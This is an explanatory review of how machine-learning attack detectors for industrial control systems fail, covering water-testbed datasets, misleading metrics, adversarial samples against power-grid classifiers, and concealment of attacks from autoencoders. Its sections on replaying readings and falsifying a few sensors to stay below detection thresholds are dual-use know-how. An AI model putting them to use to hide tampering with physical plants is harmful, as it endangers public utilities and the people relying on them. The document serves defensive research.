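# How learned attack detectors for industrial control systems fail

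## Industrial control systems and the detectors that watch them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as treating drinking water, switching a power grid or assembling products in a factory. Interfering with one can cause physical harm. In December 2015, attackers operated breakers at more than 50 Ukrainian substations and cut power to over 225,000 customers, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

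Many of the defences researchers now propose for industrial control systems are learned detectors. These are models fitted to data from the plant, and they raise an alarm when new data looks like an attack or differs from normal operation. Several have scored well on public test recordings but failed in later experiments because an attacker disguised the data, the data changed after training, or the training data already contained attacks. Understanding most of these failures requires knowing where a detector gets its data.

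### From the sensor to the historian

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, pump or breaker. The controller is often a PLC (programmable logic controller), a small specialised computer that runs the same program repeatedly. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

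The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system sits above the PLCs. It collects their readings, displays them to operators and passes the operators' commands back down. A database called the historian stores the readings, and anyone who wants to train a detector will probably start with this record of the plant's past behaviour.

A control centre may poll its field devices only every few seconds or once a minute, and *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) describes control-centre records as a partial, sampled view of what the plant does. The detector usually works from this view too. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) places the typical detector in the same part of the network as the SCADA computer and the historian, away from the sensors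 and PLCs, so it relies on reported values that may be wrong.

The effect of a false value depends on where it enters the chain. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes two cases. If the value is already false when it reaches the PLC, the PLC and the detector both use it, and the PLC controls the real process based on false data. If the value becomes false only after the PLC has used it, control continues correctly while the operators' screens, the historian and the detector receive the false version. This second kind of falsification does no physical damage alone, but an attacker can use it to hide another manipulation.

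### Equipment without authentication

Falsifying a reading would be much harder if every message carried proof of who sent it (authentication) and proof that nobody had changed it on the way (an integrity check). In industrial networks both are often missing. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level", according to NIST, and most have no integrity check either. (OT, operational technology, is the wider class of systems to which ICS belong.)

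Much of this is due to the age of the equipment. According to NIST, office computers last three to five years and industrial components ten to fifteen, while whole systems can stay in service for more than twenty. An old controller may have too little memory and processing power for added security functions, and the process may not tolerate the delay they introduce. Updating a controller often means stopping production, which owners have to plan days or weeks ahead. Some vendors withdraw support from customers who install outside security software. Anything new also has to work alongside decades-old devices that support neither authentication nor encryption (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*).

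Age can't be the whole explanation, because secure versions of the protocols have been available for over two decades, according to a statement from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk. In February 2026 CISA published guidance on insecure industrial communication. It interviewed owners and operators to learn why adoption has lagged, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and fear of downtime among the reasons. It also describes a cheaper compromise, a gateway that wraps old traffic in a secure layer but leaves traffic outside its coverage unprotected.

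A detector that checks physical behaviour can run on a separate computer and requires no change to the old controllers. It is meant to make up for the lack of authentication on the network links, but the readings it checks arrive over those same links, so an attacker may be able to falsify them.

### What detectors read and what they learn from

Detectors differ in the data they read. Some read network traffic, including which devices exchange messages, how often, and with what kinds of command. Such a detector might flag a connection between two devices that have never communicated before. Others read process measurements, such as levels, flows, pressures and pump states, and might flag a tank that keeps filling while its inlet valve is shut.

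Each kind of detector misses attacks that the other could catch. A false tank level sent in an ordinary message may not change the traffic pattern, and an intruder who has not yet affected the process will not show up in the measurements. In *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that existing approaches mainly analyse either traffic or measurements, although the two are correlated, and propose a detector that learns from both.

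The second difference is in the training data. A supervised detector learns from labeled examples of normal operation and attacks, then classifies new data as one or the other. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 65 papers, lists two difficulties in getting the attack examples: attack data is far scarcer than normal data, and the examples have to represent the attacks that might actually occur. Some researchers generate synthetic attacks to supply the missing examples.

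The alternative is to train on normal data only, which the review calls semi-supervised learning. This suits most plants, since they have plenty of normal records and few or no recorded attacks. But as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes, the detector never learns an explicit boundary between normal data and attacks. It only models normal data and measures how far new data is from it. Such a detector can in principle flag an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a harmless change, such as a newly replaced pump.

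Engineers could also write the plant's physics as equations and compare the readings with what the equations predict. Erba and Tippenhauer call detectors that do this "model-based" and those that learn the plant's behaviour from data "model-free". Learned detectors now dominate research, and *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the case for them: they need no explicit model of the process, they capture nonlinear and temporal patterns, and they have achieved strong results on the standard benchmarks. Because these detectors learn from data, only testing can show whether they have picked up the physics or some shallower regularity.

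### From residual to alarm

Most detectors that read process measurements and train on normal data use a model that produces a list of expected values $\hat{y}_t$ for $y_t$, the list of all readings at time $t$. The model either predicts the current readings from earlier ones or reconstructs them, typically with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from those. Training on normal data makes the expected values accurate for normal operation, but they should be less accurate for unfamiliar data.

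The gap between a reading and its expected value is the residual. The detector combines the residuals into a single anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, $\tau$. Kravchik and colleagues use a rule that shows how much depends on the combining step. At each moment $k$ they take the largest gap across all sensors:

$$r_k = \max_i |\hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i}|$$

They then take the smallest $r_k$ in a short window of consecutive readings and raise an alarm only if it exceeds $\tau$. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the window holds three readings. Gaps of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.04 raise no alarm because the smallest is 0.02, so the detector ignores the spike as probable noise. Gaps of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.18 do raise an alarm because the smallest is 0.15. A longer window reduces false alarms from brief spikes but also misses more brief attacks. Other detectors average the errors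 across sensors.

A supervised classifier computes a score for the attack class directly, without a residual, but someone still has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

Defenders commonly set the threshold by running the detector on normal data held back from training and picking a value that few normal readings exceed. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

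The scheme works only if a false reading produces a large residual, which requires the model to have learned how readings depend on one another. Two kinds of dependence matter most. Spatial consistency is agreement between sensors at the same moment. For example, if the flow meter shows water entering a tank and nothing leaving, the level should be rising. Temporal consistency is agreement between a sensor's current reading and its past ones. A level that jumps from half full to full within one second is suspect whatever the other sensors show. A detector that examines each sensor separately can't check spatial consistency.

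### SWaT, WADI and BATADAL

Operators rarely publish recordings of attacks on working plants, so researchers test on a few public datasets. Two of the three most relevant here come from testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD).

SWaT is a small but complete water treatment plant with six stages, each controlled by its own PLC, and an output of five gallons (about 19 litres) a minute. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant continuously for 11 days in December 2015. The historian logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, producing 946,722 samples, and the team also recorded network traffic. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and the team launched 36 attacks over the remaining four, most lasting between a few minutes and an hour. Twenty-six attacks each targeted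 a single point in a single stage. SUTD's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 attacks, so the figure varies between papers.

How the data was recorded affects what a detector can learn from it. The team began with empty tanks, and the plant took about five hours to settle, so the "normal" data begins with a start-up period. The labels come from a log of when each attack began and ended, but an attack's physical effects can outlast it. After one 12-minute attack, the readings took nearly two hours to stabilise. If a detector kept flagging the disturbance during that time, the labels would count its correct alarms as false.

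The WADI dataset comes from a water distribution testbed. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation, and 15 attacks over two further days. In 2019 SUTD issued a new version that leaves out readings from periods when the plant was unstable, and corrected the dates in the attack table.

BATADAL began as a competition to detect attacks on C-Town, a medium-sized water distribution network. Seven teams presented their entries in 2017. According to WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*, the organisers supplied simulated SCADA data with 43 variables and judged the entries on how quickly and accurately they detected attacks.

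| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Water treatment testbed | Water distribution testbed | Simulated distribution network |
| Variables | 51 | 123 | 43 |
| Normal data | 7 days | 14 days | 1 year |
| Data with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | About 6 months for training, 3 months for testing |
| Attacks | 36 | 15 | Several in each part |

Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Between Zeros and Ones* that SWaT and WADI remain de facto benchmarks. Both datasets come from water testbeds at the same university, but their attacks differ. The researchers cut the recordings into short windows and measured simple features of each, such as steady trends, sudden jumps and repeating patterns. Repeating patterns were most prominent in WADI's attacks and frozen readings in SWaT's. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on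 the other.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four numbers recur in the literature. Recall is the share of attack data that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal data that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged data that really is an attack, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

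If a plant records every sensor once a second, it collects 86,400 readings a day. During a day with one ten-minute attack, 600 readings fall under attack and 85,800 are normal. A detector with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 would flag 360 of the attack readings and 858 of the normal ones. Only about 30% of the 1,218 flagged readings would come from the attack, and the F1 score would be about 0.40.

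A false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms because it applies to a very large number of normal readings. If the rate fell to 0.1% with recall unchanged, the detector would flag about 86 normal readings and precision would rise to roughly 81%.

Accuracy, the share of all readings that the detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The detector in the example is 98.7% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.3% accurate. Erba and Tippenhauer recommend recall because the imbalance between normal and attack data does not bias it. Recall is informative only alongside a false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

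Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are in the test data. If a tenth of a day's readings are taken during attacks, the same detector's precision rises to about 87% and its F1 to 0.71. Test recordings concentrate their attacks in a few days, but a working plant might go years without one, and nearly every alarm there would be false.

A flagged reading is also not the same as an alarm on an operator's screen. The 858 false flags might appear as one continuous alarm lasting about 14 minutes or as hundreds of separate ones. The 360 correct flags might all fall in the last six minutes of the attack, which is too late if the tank overflowed in the third minute.

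F1 also hides differences between attacks. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate attack windows from normal ones in SWaT. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 85.44%. When the classifier also had to identify the type of behaviour, such as a slow trend or a sudden jump, its macro F1 fell to 37.84%. Part of that drop is expected because the task is harder and has more classes, and the behaviour labels came from the researchers' own formulas. Still, an operator might respond to a slammed valve with an emergency stop and to a slowly shifting sensor with a recalibration, and the 85.44% score doesn't show that the classifier distinguishes such cases poorly.

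### Evasion, poisoning and distribution shift

In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and alters the data it receives, so that readings that would have scored above the threshold score below it. Concealment is the form of evasion most specific to industrial plants. The attacker falsifies sensor readings to hide a physical disturbance already under way. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, which changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and falsified the readings that would have revealed the change. Replay is a simple kind of concealment in which the attacker replaces current readings with old recordings of normal operation.

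Erba and Tippenhauer argue that public datasets do not adequately represent false signals designed to escape a detector, so a high score on SWaT may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches an attacker who is trying to hide.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to treat the readings of a planned attack as normal. The residual is then smaller when the attack arrives. The attacker needs some influence over the training data, which they can gain if the model is periodically retrained on fresh plant data.

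Distribution shift needs no attacker. It is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it later meets. Moriano and colleagues define the version that unfolds over time, which the literature calls concept drift, in terms of probabilities. Let $X$ be the readings and $Y$ the label, normal or attack. Drift occurs when their joint distribution changes:

$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,Y)$$

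Since $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X)$, the change can come from either factor. In a hot summer, a water network may carry flows that were rare in the spring, so $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y|X)$ does not. If engineers raise a tank's set point, a level that used to indicate trouble becomes routine, so $P(Y|X)$ changes. Seven days of training data contain very little of either kind of change. The attacks can also differ from those in the training data, which matters most for supervised classifiers.

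Results on evasion and poisoning depend heavily on what the experimenters let the attacker know and manipulate. A white-box attacker knows the detector's inner workings, including its parameters and threshold, while a black-box attacker does not. The black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' work knows that the defender uses deep learning but knows neither the architecture nor the threshold, and cannot discover them by trial and error because a wrong guess might raise the alarm.

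How well white-box experiments measure real danger is debatable. Kravchik and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that state-sponsored groups, which have the resources to learn a great deal about a target, commonly attack industrial systems. That seems fair for a worst case, but a defender who wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed will learn more from black-box results.

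An attacker may be able to read every sensor but falsify only some, or may be able to read only the sensors they can falsify. Erba and colleagues test both situations and also vary how much past data the attacker has collected. Large plants divide their sensors among many PLCs, often of different makes, so it is usually more realistic to assume a constrained attacker, who can falsify only some of the sensors. This constraint can also help the defender, because the other sensors still report the true state of the plant, and a detector that checks spatial consistency can compare the false readings with theirs.

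## Classifiers trained on power-grid attacks

Supervised classifiers are trained on examples of attacks, which gives them an apparent advantage over detectors trained only on normal operation. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether that advantage remains when someone slightly alters the attack data. They trained two common classifiers on recordings from a small power grid. Altering the data lowered the classifiers' scores, and retraining on altered samples raised them again. The detailed results are harder to interpret, mainly because both classifiers performed poorly even on the unaltered test data.

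### The testbed and its data

Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built the testbed, a scaled-down grid with two generators and four relays. Each relay is a protective device that opens its own breaker when measurements suggest a fault on the line, but it cannot distinguish a real fault from a faked one.

Every data point has 128 features. Four measurement units supply 29 each, including frequency, impedance, and the size and phase angle of voltages and currents. The remaining 12 come from control-panel logs, relay logs and alerts from Snort, a program that scans network traffic for intrusions.

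Anthi and colleagues list five attack scenarios: a short circuit, line maintenance, false commands that open a breaker, changed settings that stop a relay from responding to real faults, and false measurements that imitate a fault. The first two also happen without an attack, and the researchers don't explain how these scenarios differ from the "natural events" they count as benign. Such data was originally used to help operators decide whether a disturbance was natural or hostile, which was the aim of Borges Hink, Beaver and colleagues (2014) in *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*.

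The dataset contains 55,663 malicious points and 22,714 benign ones, so 71% of it is attack data.

### Trees, forests and saliency maps

A decision tree classifies a point through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a cut-off. It might first test whether a certain current is above 0.4, then whether the frequency is below 0.2, and so on until it reaches a label. Training selects the tests that best separate the labeled examples. J48 is the decision tree in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and classifies by majority vote. A small change that moves a reading past a cut-off can change one tree's answer, but it is less likely to change the majority vote.

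The alteration method came from research on neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, started from the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $x_i$ is one input feature. A large derivative means that a small change in the feature moves the score a lot. The saliency map uses these derivatives to identify the features that most affect the answer, so an attacker can leave the rest alone. In their experiments, altering about 4% of the features on average produced the wrong answer they wanted 97% of the time.

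Trees have no useful derivatives because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off, then jumps. Anthi and colleagues therefore computed the map on a separate neural network and gave the altered samples to the trees. They relied on transferability, the tendency of samples that fool one model to fool others. Their "grey-box" attacker is an insider, such as the chief network engineer, who has the full dataset and knows which features the detector uses but not how it is configured.

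### Two sets of results

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) first released the work as a preprint under the same title, and the two versions report rather different numbers. The table lists the random forest first and J48 second. The scores for a classifier that always gives the same answer can be calculated from the class counts.

| | Preprint (2020) | Published version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
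| F1 in cross-validation | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| F1 on the unaltered test set | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| F1 of the best constant answer on the test set | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Fall under alteration, in percentage points | 16 / 20 | 6 / 11 |
| Share of attacks in the test set | 71% | 29% |

The high scores come from cross-validation, which splits the training data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The falls are measured from the much lower scores on the test set. The preprint's 16-point fall for the forest therefore starts from 0.67; subtracting it from the cross-validation score of 0.93 would wrongly give 0.77 under attack. The preprint gives 0.57, but its confusion matrix (the counts of right and wrong answers for each class) works out to 0.51, which fits the stated fall.

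Several of these scores are little or no better than a detector could get by always giving the same answer. On the full dataset, a detector that always answers "attack" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.71, so its F1 for the attack class is 0.83. Anthi and colleagues instead report a weighted average, in which each class's F1 is weighted by its number of data points. Always answering "attack" scores zero on the benign class, so its weighted F1 is 0.71 × 0.83, or 0.59. A score of 0.93 is well above that baseline, but 0.67 is only slightly above it. For the published version, the team removed most of the attacks from the test set so that benign points would outnumber them. Always answering "benign" then scores 0.60, the same as J48 and 0.01 below the random forest.

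The published confusion matrices show the forest's performance more clearly than F1 does. Before any alteration, the forest flagged 54% of the attack points and 38% of the benign ones. Random flagging would produce equal rates for both classes, so the forest was only modestly better than chance. Its false alarm rate would make it unusable in a control room.

Under one of the most damaging alterations, the forest's recall fell from 54% to 34%, and J48's fell from 56% to 27%. (The matrices for altered data seem to swap the two models' benign counts, but recall depends only on the attack counts.) Both models then flagged attacks less often than normal operation. The forest's F1 fell by only six points because benign points make up most of the weighted score and the team altered only the attacks.

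Other settings of the same method made the altered attacks easier to detect than the originals, raising recall to 61% for the random forest and 68% for J48. The reported falls are the worst results from a grid of settings, which the team picked after seeing how the detectors responded. An insider who couldn't test samples against the real detector would not know which settings to use and might make the attack more conspicuous.

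### What the random split allows

Anthi and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the points to training and 40% to testing. *Method for Extracting Patterns of Coordinated Network Attacks on Electric Power CPS* (2020) divides the same data into 37 more specific event scenarios. That averages about 2,100 points per scenario, so a random split almost certainly puts parts of the same event in both sets. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of 18 earlier surveys, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues identify this as a recurring weakness. Neighbouring readings in an industrial process closely resemble each other, so the classifier is tested on near-copies of its training data and scores higher than it would on a new event.

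Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured the effect of data splitting on a different grid dataset. Their random forest had a macro F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the data before splitting it, and 0.93 when they kept blocks of time intact. When they trained only on earlier data and tested on later data, it averaged 0.88 over eight splits and scored 0.80 on the last quarter of the recordings. They attribute most of the loss to changes in the data over time, and only 0.03 to near-copies of training samples in the test set. Even the 0.80 may be too high, because each type of attack came from its own recording session and the forest could have learned to recognise the sessions.

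Two datasets related to the power-grid data, recorded on a gas pipeline and a water tank, had a similar problem. The makers' page, *ics data sets*, warns that some attacks ran at one gas pressure and normal operation at another, so a classifier could "detect" attacks by reading the pressure setting. The page reports no such flaw in the power-grid data.

Near-copies may account for some of the 0.93, but they can't explain the drop to 0.67, because a random test set contains near-copies too and should give about the same score as cross-validation. In the preprint, the training and test sets also had the same share of attacks. The team may have scaled or rounded the test data differently from the training data, but that is a guess, and neither version of the paper explains the gap. Without an explanation, it is hard to know how much of the later fall comes from a weakness of decision trees and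 how much from a problem in this experiment.

### Whether the altered measurements could occur

The saliency method treats the 128 features as independent numbers. On a real line, impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, so changing only one of the three makes the record inconsistent. In one of Anthi and colleagues' examples, a voltage phase angle moves from 0.76 to 1.00 on a normalised scale while two current readings do not change. They did not check whether the altered points obeyed the physics of the grid. They also did not work out how an attacker would produce them, which would be especially hard for the features that come from security logs.

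These results are therefore better read as a stress test of the classifier than as a forecast of what an intruder could do. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) notes that false measurements must satisfy the grid's physical constraints to evade both conventional checks and a learned detector.

A detector can still fail when attacks have to obey physical constraints. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on a simulated 14-bus grid, a standard test case in power engineering, and allowed only alterations that kept all the measurements consistent with the simulation's power-flow equations. Macro F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. Their attacker has to know the layout of the grid and see the detector's confidence that each attempt is an attack, which is more than Anthi and colleagues' insider can do. The simulation also used a simplified linear model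 of the grid, and attacks designed for that model do not generally pass the fuller checks that grid operators run.

Anthi and colleagues' method may also have been too weak, because a forest that withstands samples made to fool another model may still be easy to fool directly. On their other dataset, Hoque and colleagues found that samples made to fool a neural network lowered the forest's macro F1 from 0.96 to 0.80, no more than random changes did (0.79). The score fell to 0.67 when the attacker tested alterations against the forest itself.

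### Retraining on altered samples

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled altered attacks to the training data. For the published version, Anthi and colleagues took a random 10% of the altered points that had hurt each model most, retrained the model with them, and averaged the results over ten draws. The random forest improved against every setting of the alteration method, with a best F1 of 0.76. J48 had a best F1 of 0.80 but improved significantly on only about 30% of the settings.

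The test was easy because the retrained models had already seen some of the attack points in a slightly different form. The team made the altered training samples from attack points in the test set, then tested the models on the same set of attack points altered with other settings. The team reported only F1 for the retrained models, so it is unclear whether these models still flagged more than a third of normal data.

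All the altered samples also came from a single method. Anthi and colleagues acknowledge that a defender can't anticipate every kind of alteration. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) finds the same limit across intrusion detection, where most adversarial training relies on patterns fixed in advance.

Hoque and colleagues' results suggest that a retrained detector remains weakest against the strongest attack. Retraining raised macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.93 against random changes, and from 0.34 to 0.55 against an attacker who tested alterations on the detector and could change both network and physical features. On the simulated grid, physically consistent attacks had cut recall to 0.26 when the attacker could exploit unmetered lines. Retraining on the same kind of attack raised recall to 0.53, clearly better than retraining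 on unconstrained alterations, but the detector still missed nearly half of the attacks.

They also tried adding random noise to the input and taking a majority vote over the answers. This raised macro F1 from 0.67 to 0.80 against the attacker who tested physical alterations on the forest, but the false-positive rate rose to 9.1%. At two data windows a second, that is nearly 16,000 false positives a day.

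Resistance to altered versions of known attacks is also a poor predictor of performance on new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that such resistance overstated detection of unfamiliar attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points in ordinary network traffic.

### Altered attacks as training data for SWaT

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used the saliency method for a different purpose, to make up for scarce attack data. They generated 112,480 altered samples from the SWaT attack recording, added them to the 410,400 normal records, and trained three tree-based classifiers on the mixture. They tested the classifiers on the original attack recording and reported 95% accuracy.

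Of the 449,919 records in that recording, 88% are normal. The random forest labeled every record normal, so it missed all 53,900 attack records but still had an accuracy of 88%. Its F1 was 0.94 because the team computed F1 for the normal class. A single decision tree caught 31,973 attack records in its best run and 46 in its worst. Gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones, did best. It caught about 63% of the attack records and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.77 on the attack class.

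This result is useful for one of the three classifiers, and it suggests that generated samples can partly make up for the lack of attack data. But the samples were made by altering attacks from the same recording as the test data, so the classifier was in effect trained on versions of the attacks it was tested on. A plant with no recorded attacks could not use this procedure.

### Disturbing the timing of messages

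The insider in the power-grid experiment needs the detector's dataset and feature list. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a weakness that requires neither. Many network detectors for industrial devices summarise traffic over short windows of time before classifying it, so the summaries depend on when messages arrive as well as what they contain. Changes in timing can therefore distort a summary while the messages remain valid. The paper calls the distorted summary a phantom state. This also avoids the objection about impossible feature values, at least partly, because the detector computes its features from real traffic, although some of the resulting summaries still failed basic arithmetic checks.

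The effect depended heavily on the type of attack. Across 14 attack categories in two datasets, the random forest lost almost no detections in several categories and more than three quarters in two others. Some of those losses occurred because a window was left with no messages, so the classifier had nothing to classify. A defender could watch for such gaps.

Timing checks gave some protection. In the category the researchers examined most closely, 84% of the traffic with the smallest distortions escaped a combination of four checks, compared with 34% of the traffic with the largest distortions. The larger distortions also misled the classifiers most. Most of the protection came from comparing actual with expected arrival times. A check calibrated to each connection's normal variation caught very little.

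## Autoencoders guarding a water network

Unlike the power-grid classifiers, an autoencoder needs no labeled attacks for training. Taormina and Galelli (2018), in *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks*, designed one to detect attacks on water distribution systems. Two years later, both joined Erba and colleagues in testing whether an attacker could hide a disturbance from it by falsifying sensor readings. The attacker succeeded in most of the tests, sometimes by changing the readings of only a few sensors.

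### How the detector decides

An autoencoder compresses the readings before it rebuilds them, so it has to rely on how they vary together. For example, a pump's flow depends on whether the pump is on and on the pressures either side of it, so the autoencoder doesn't need to store all four values separately. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the reconstruction error over the normal records, as *Real-Time Detection of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Water Distribution Systems Using Deep Learning* (2017) explains.

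The detector combines the gaps across all sensors into a mean squared error. If $x_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction and there are $n$ sensors, the error at one moment is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Squaring makes large gaps count far more than small ones, while dividing by $n$ dilutes a gap in any single sensor. Suppose a network has 43 sensors with readings scaled from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.003, and the autoencoder rebuilds 42 of the readings perfectly. A gap of 0.3 in the remaining sensor gives an error of 0.09/43, or about 0.002, which raises no alarm, while a gap of 0.4 gives about 0.004, which is enough to raise one. The rule that Kravchik and colleagues use avoids this dilution because it takes the largest gap across all sensors.

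Taormina and Galelli set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, so 0.5% of the training moments lie above it. The detector averages the error over a window of recent readings to suppress brief spikes, and raises an alarm only if that average exceeds the threshold. Erba and colleagues used a 45-minute window for BATADAL, where they had a reading every 15 minutes, and a one-minute window for WADI, where they had one every second.

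They could not use the published BATADAL data because the competition's organisers had already falsified some readings to hide the attacks, so they simulated the same 14 attacks again without the concealment. They used 82 sensors from two of the WADI testbed's three stages, leaving out the stage that only recycles water.

Even when the attacks were not concealed, the detector missed 40% of the attack data on BATADAL and 32% on WADI (recall of 0.60 and 0.68). Its false-positive rate was 1% on both, which amounts to about one falsely flagged reading a day at BATADAL's sampling rate and more than 800 at WADI's.

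### Hiding a disturbance

Let $x$ be the true readings during a disturbance and $\delta$ the changes an attacker makes to them. The attacker needs

$$\varepsilon(x + \delta) \leq \theta, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every sensor out of reach}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold. Nothing in this condition requires the false readings to make sense to an engineer. They only have to keep one average below one number.

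Erba and colleagues compared three ways of getting an attack's sensor readings past the detector. Replay substitutes readings from the same time of day a few days earlier. Their white-box method uses the detector's error to search for readings that pass. Their black-box method has no access to the detector. It learns the plant's usual behavior from intercepted normal data, then changes the disturbed readings to resemble that behavior. They measured recall only on attack data, first with every sensor under the attacker's control and then with only the sensors connected to one PLC.

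| Recall of the detector | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box, one PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box, one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |

When attackers falsified every sensor, the crudest method, replaying old readings, worked best. These are real readings that the plant once produced together, so they agree with one another and the autoencoder reconstructs them accurately. The detector receives no independent data that would show they are out of date.

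Replay beat the white-box method on BATADAL, so the white-box result doesn't mark the limit of what an attacker can achieve. The white-box search ran under a time limit so that it could keep up with the plant, and Erba and colleagues say that its solutions are not necessarily optimal. It reduced recall to 0.14, and a better search might reduce it further.

Keeping the plant's records secret gives only limited protection. On BATADAL, cutting the black-box attacker's normal data to 5% of the original raised the detector's average recall from 0.14 to 0.22, still far below 0.60. For WADI, the paper reports an average recall of 0.24 with 5% of the data in its main text but 0.50 in its appendix, so it is unclear how much the shortage of data helped the detector.

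### When replay makes an attack easier to see

Replaying only some of the sensors to hide an attack can make it easier to detect. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. On WADI, replaying 30 of the 82 raised recall from 0.68 to 0.89.

The cause is spatial inconsistency. Replayed flow readings may show a tank filling while the live level sensor shows it emptying, which hardly ever happens in the training data. The autoencoder reconstructs each reading from all the readings, so the conflict can make it reconstruct even correct readings poorly. This is good evidence that the detector learns relationships between sensors, as described on its public code page, *AutoEncoders for Event Detection (AEED)*.

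A defender should not count on detecting an attacker who replays only some of the sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises recall whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, but their own results are more mixed. Replaying the sensors of a single PLC on BATADAL cut recall to 0.36, almost as low as the more elaborate methods did. One likely reason is that sensors on the same PLC tend to measure the same pumps and pipes, so replaying them together preserves their strongest relationships. Replaying 70 of WADI's 82 sensors also lowered recall, to 0.55. In the tests that varied the number of sensors, the team replayed the ones that its white-box method had changed most often, which may not be the best ones to replay.

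### Why four sensors were enough

The white-box method needed very few sensors on WADI. With 4 of the 82 under its control, it cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

Averaging the squared gaps across all sensors helps to explain this. If a disturbance leaves four of the 82 sensors with a gap of 0.5 each and the other 78 with a gap of 0.02, the four sensors contribute 97% of the total squared error. If an attacker can replace those four readings with values that the autoencoder reconstructs well, the mean error falls from about 0.013 to 0.0004, even though the other 78 readings are still genuine. In practice, the replacements also alter the other reconstructions, so finding suitable values is harder than this arithmetic suggests. But a disturbance is still easy to hide from a detector that averages the error when most of that error comes from a few sensors.

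The figure of four is a best case for the attacker, because Erba and colleagues chose the sensors in hindsight, picking for each attack the ones that mattered most when every sensor was available. An intruder is limited to whatever sensors the compromised equipment carries. The one-PLC results are more realistic in this respect, and the white-box method also reached 0.12 on WADI in those results.

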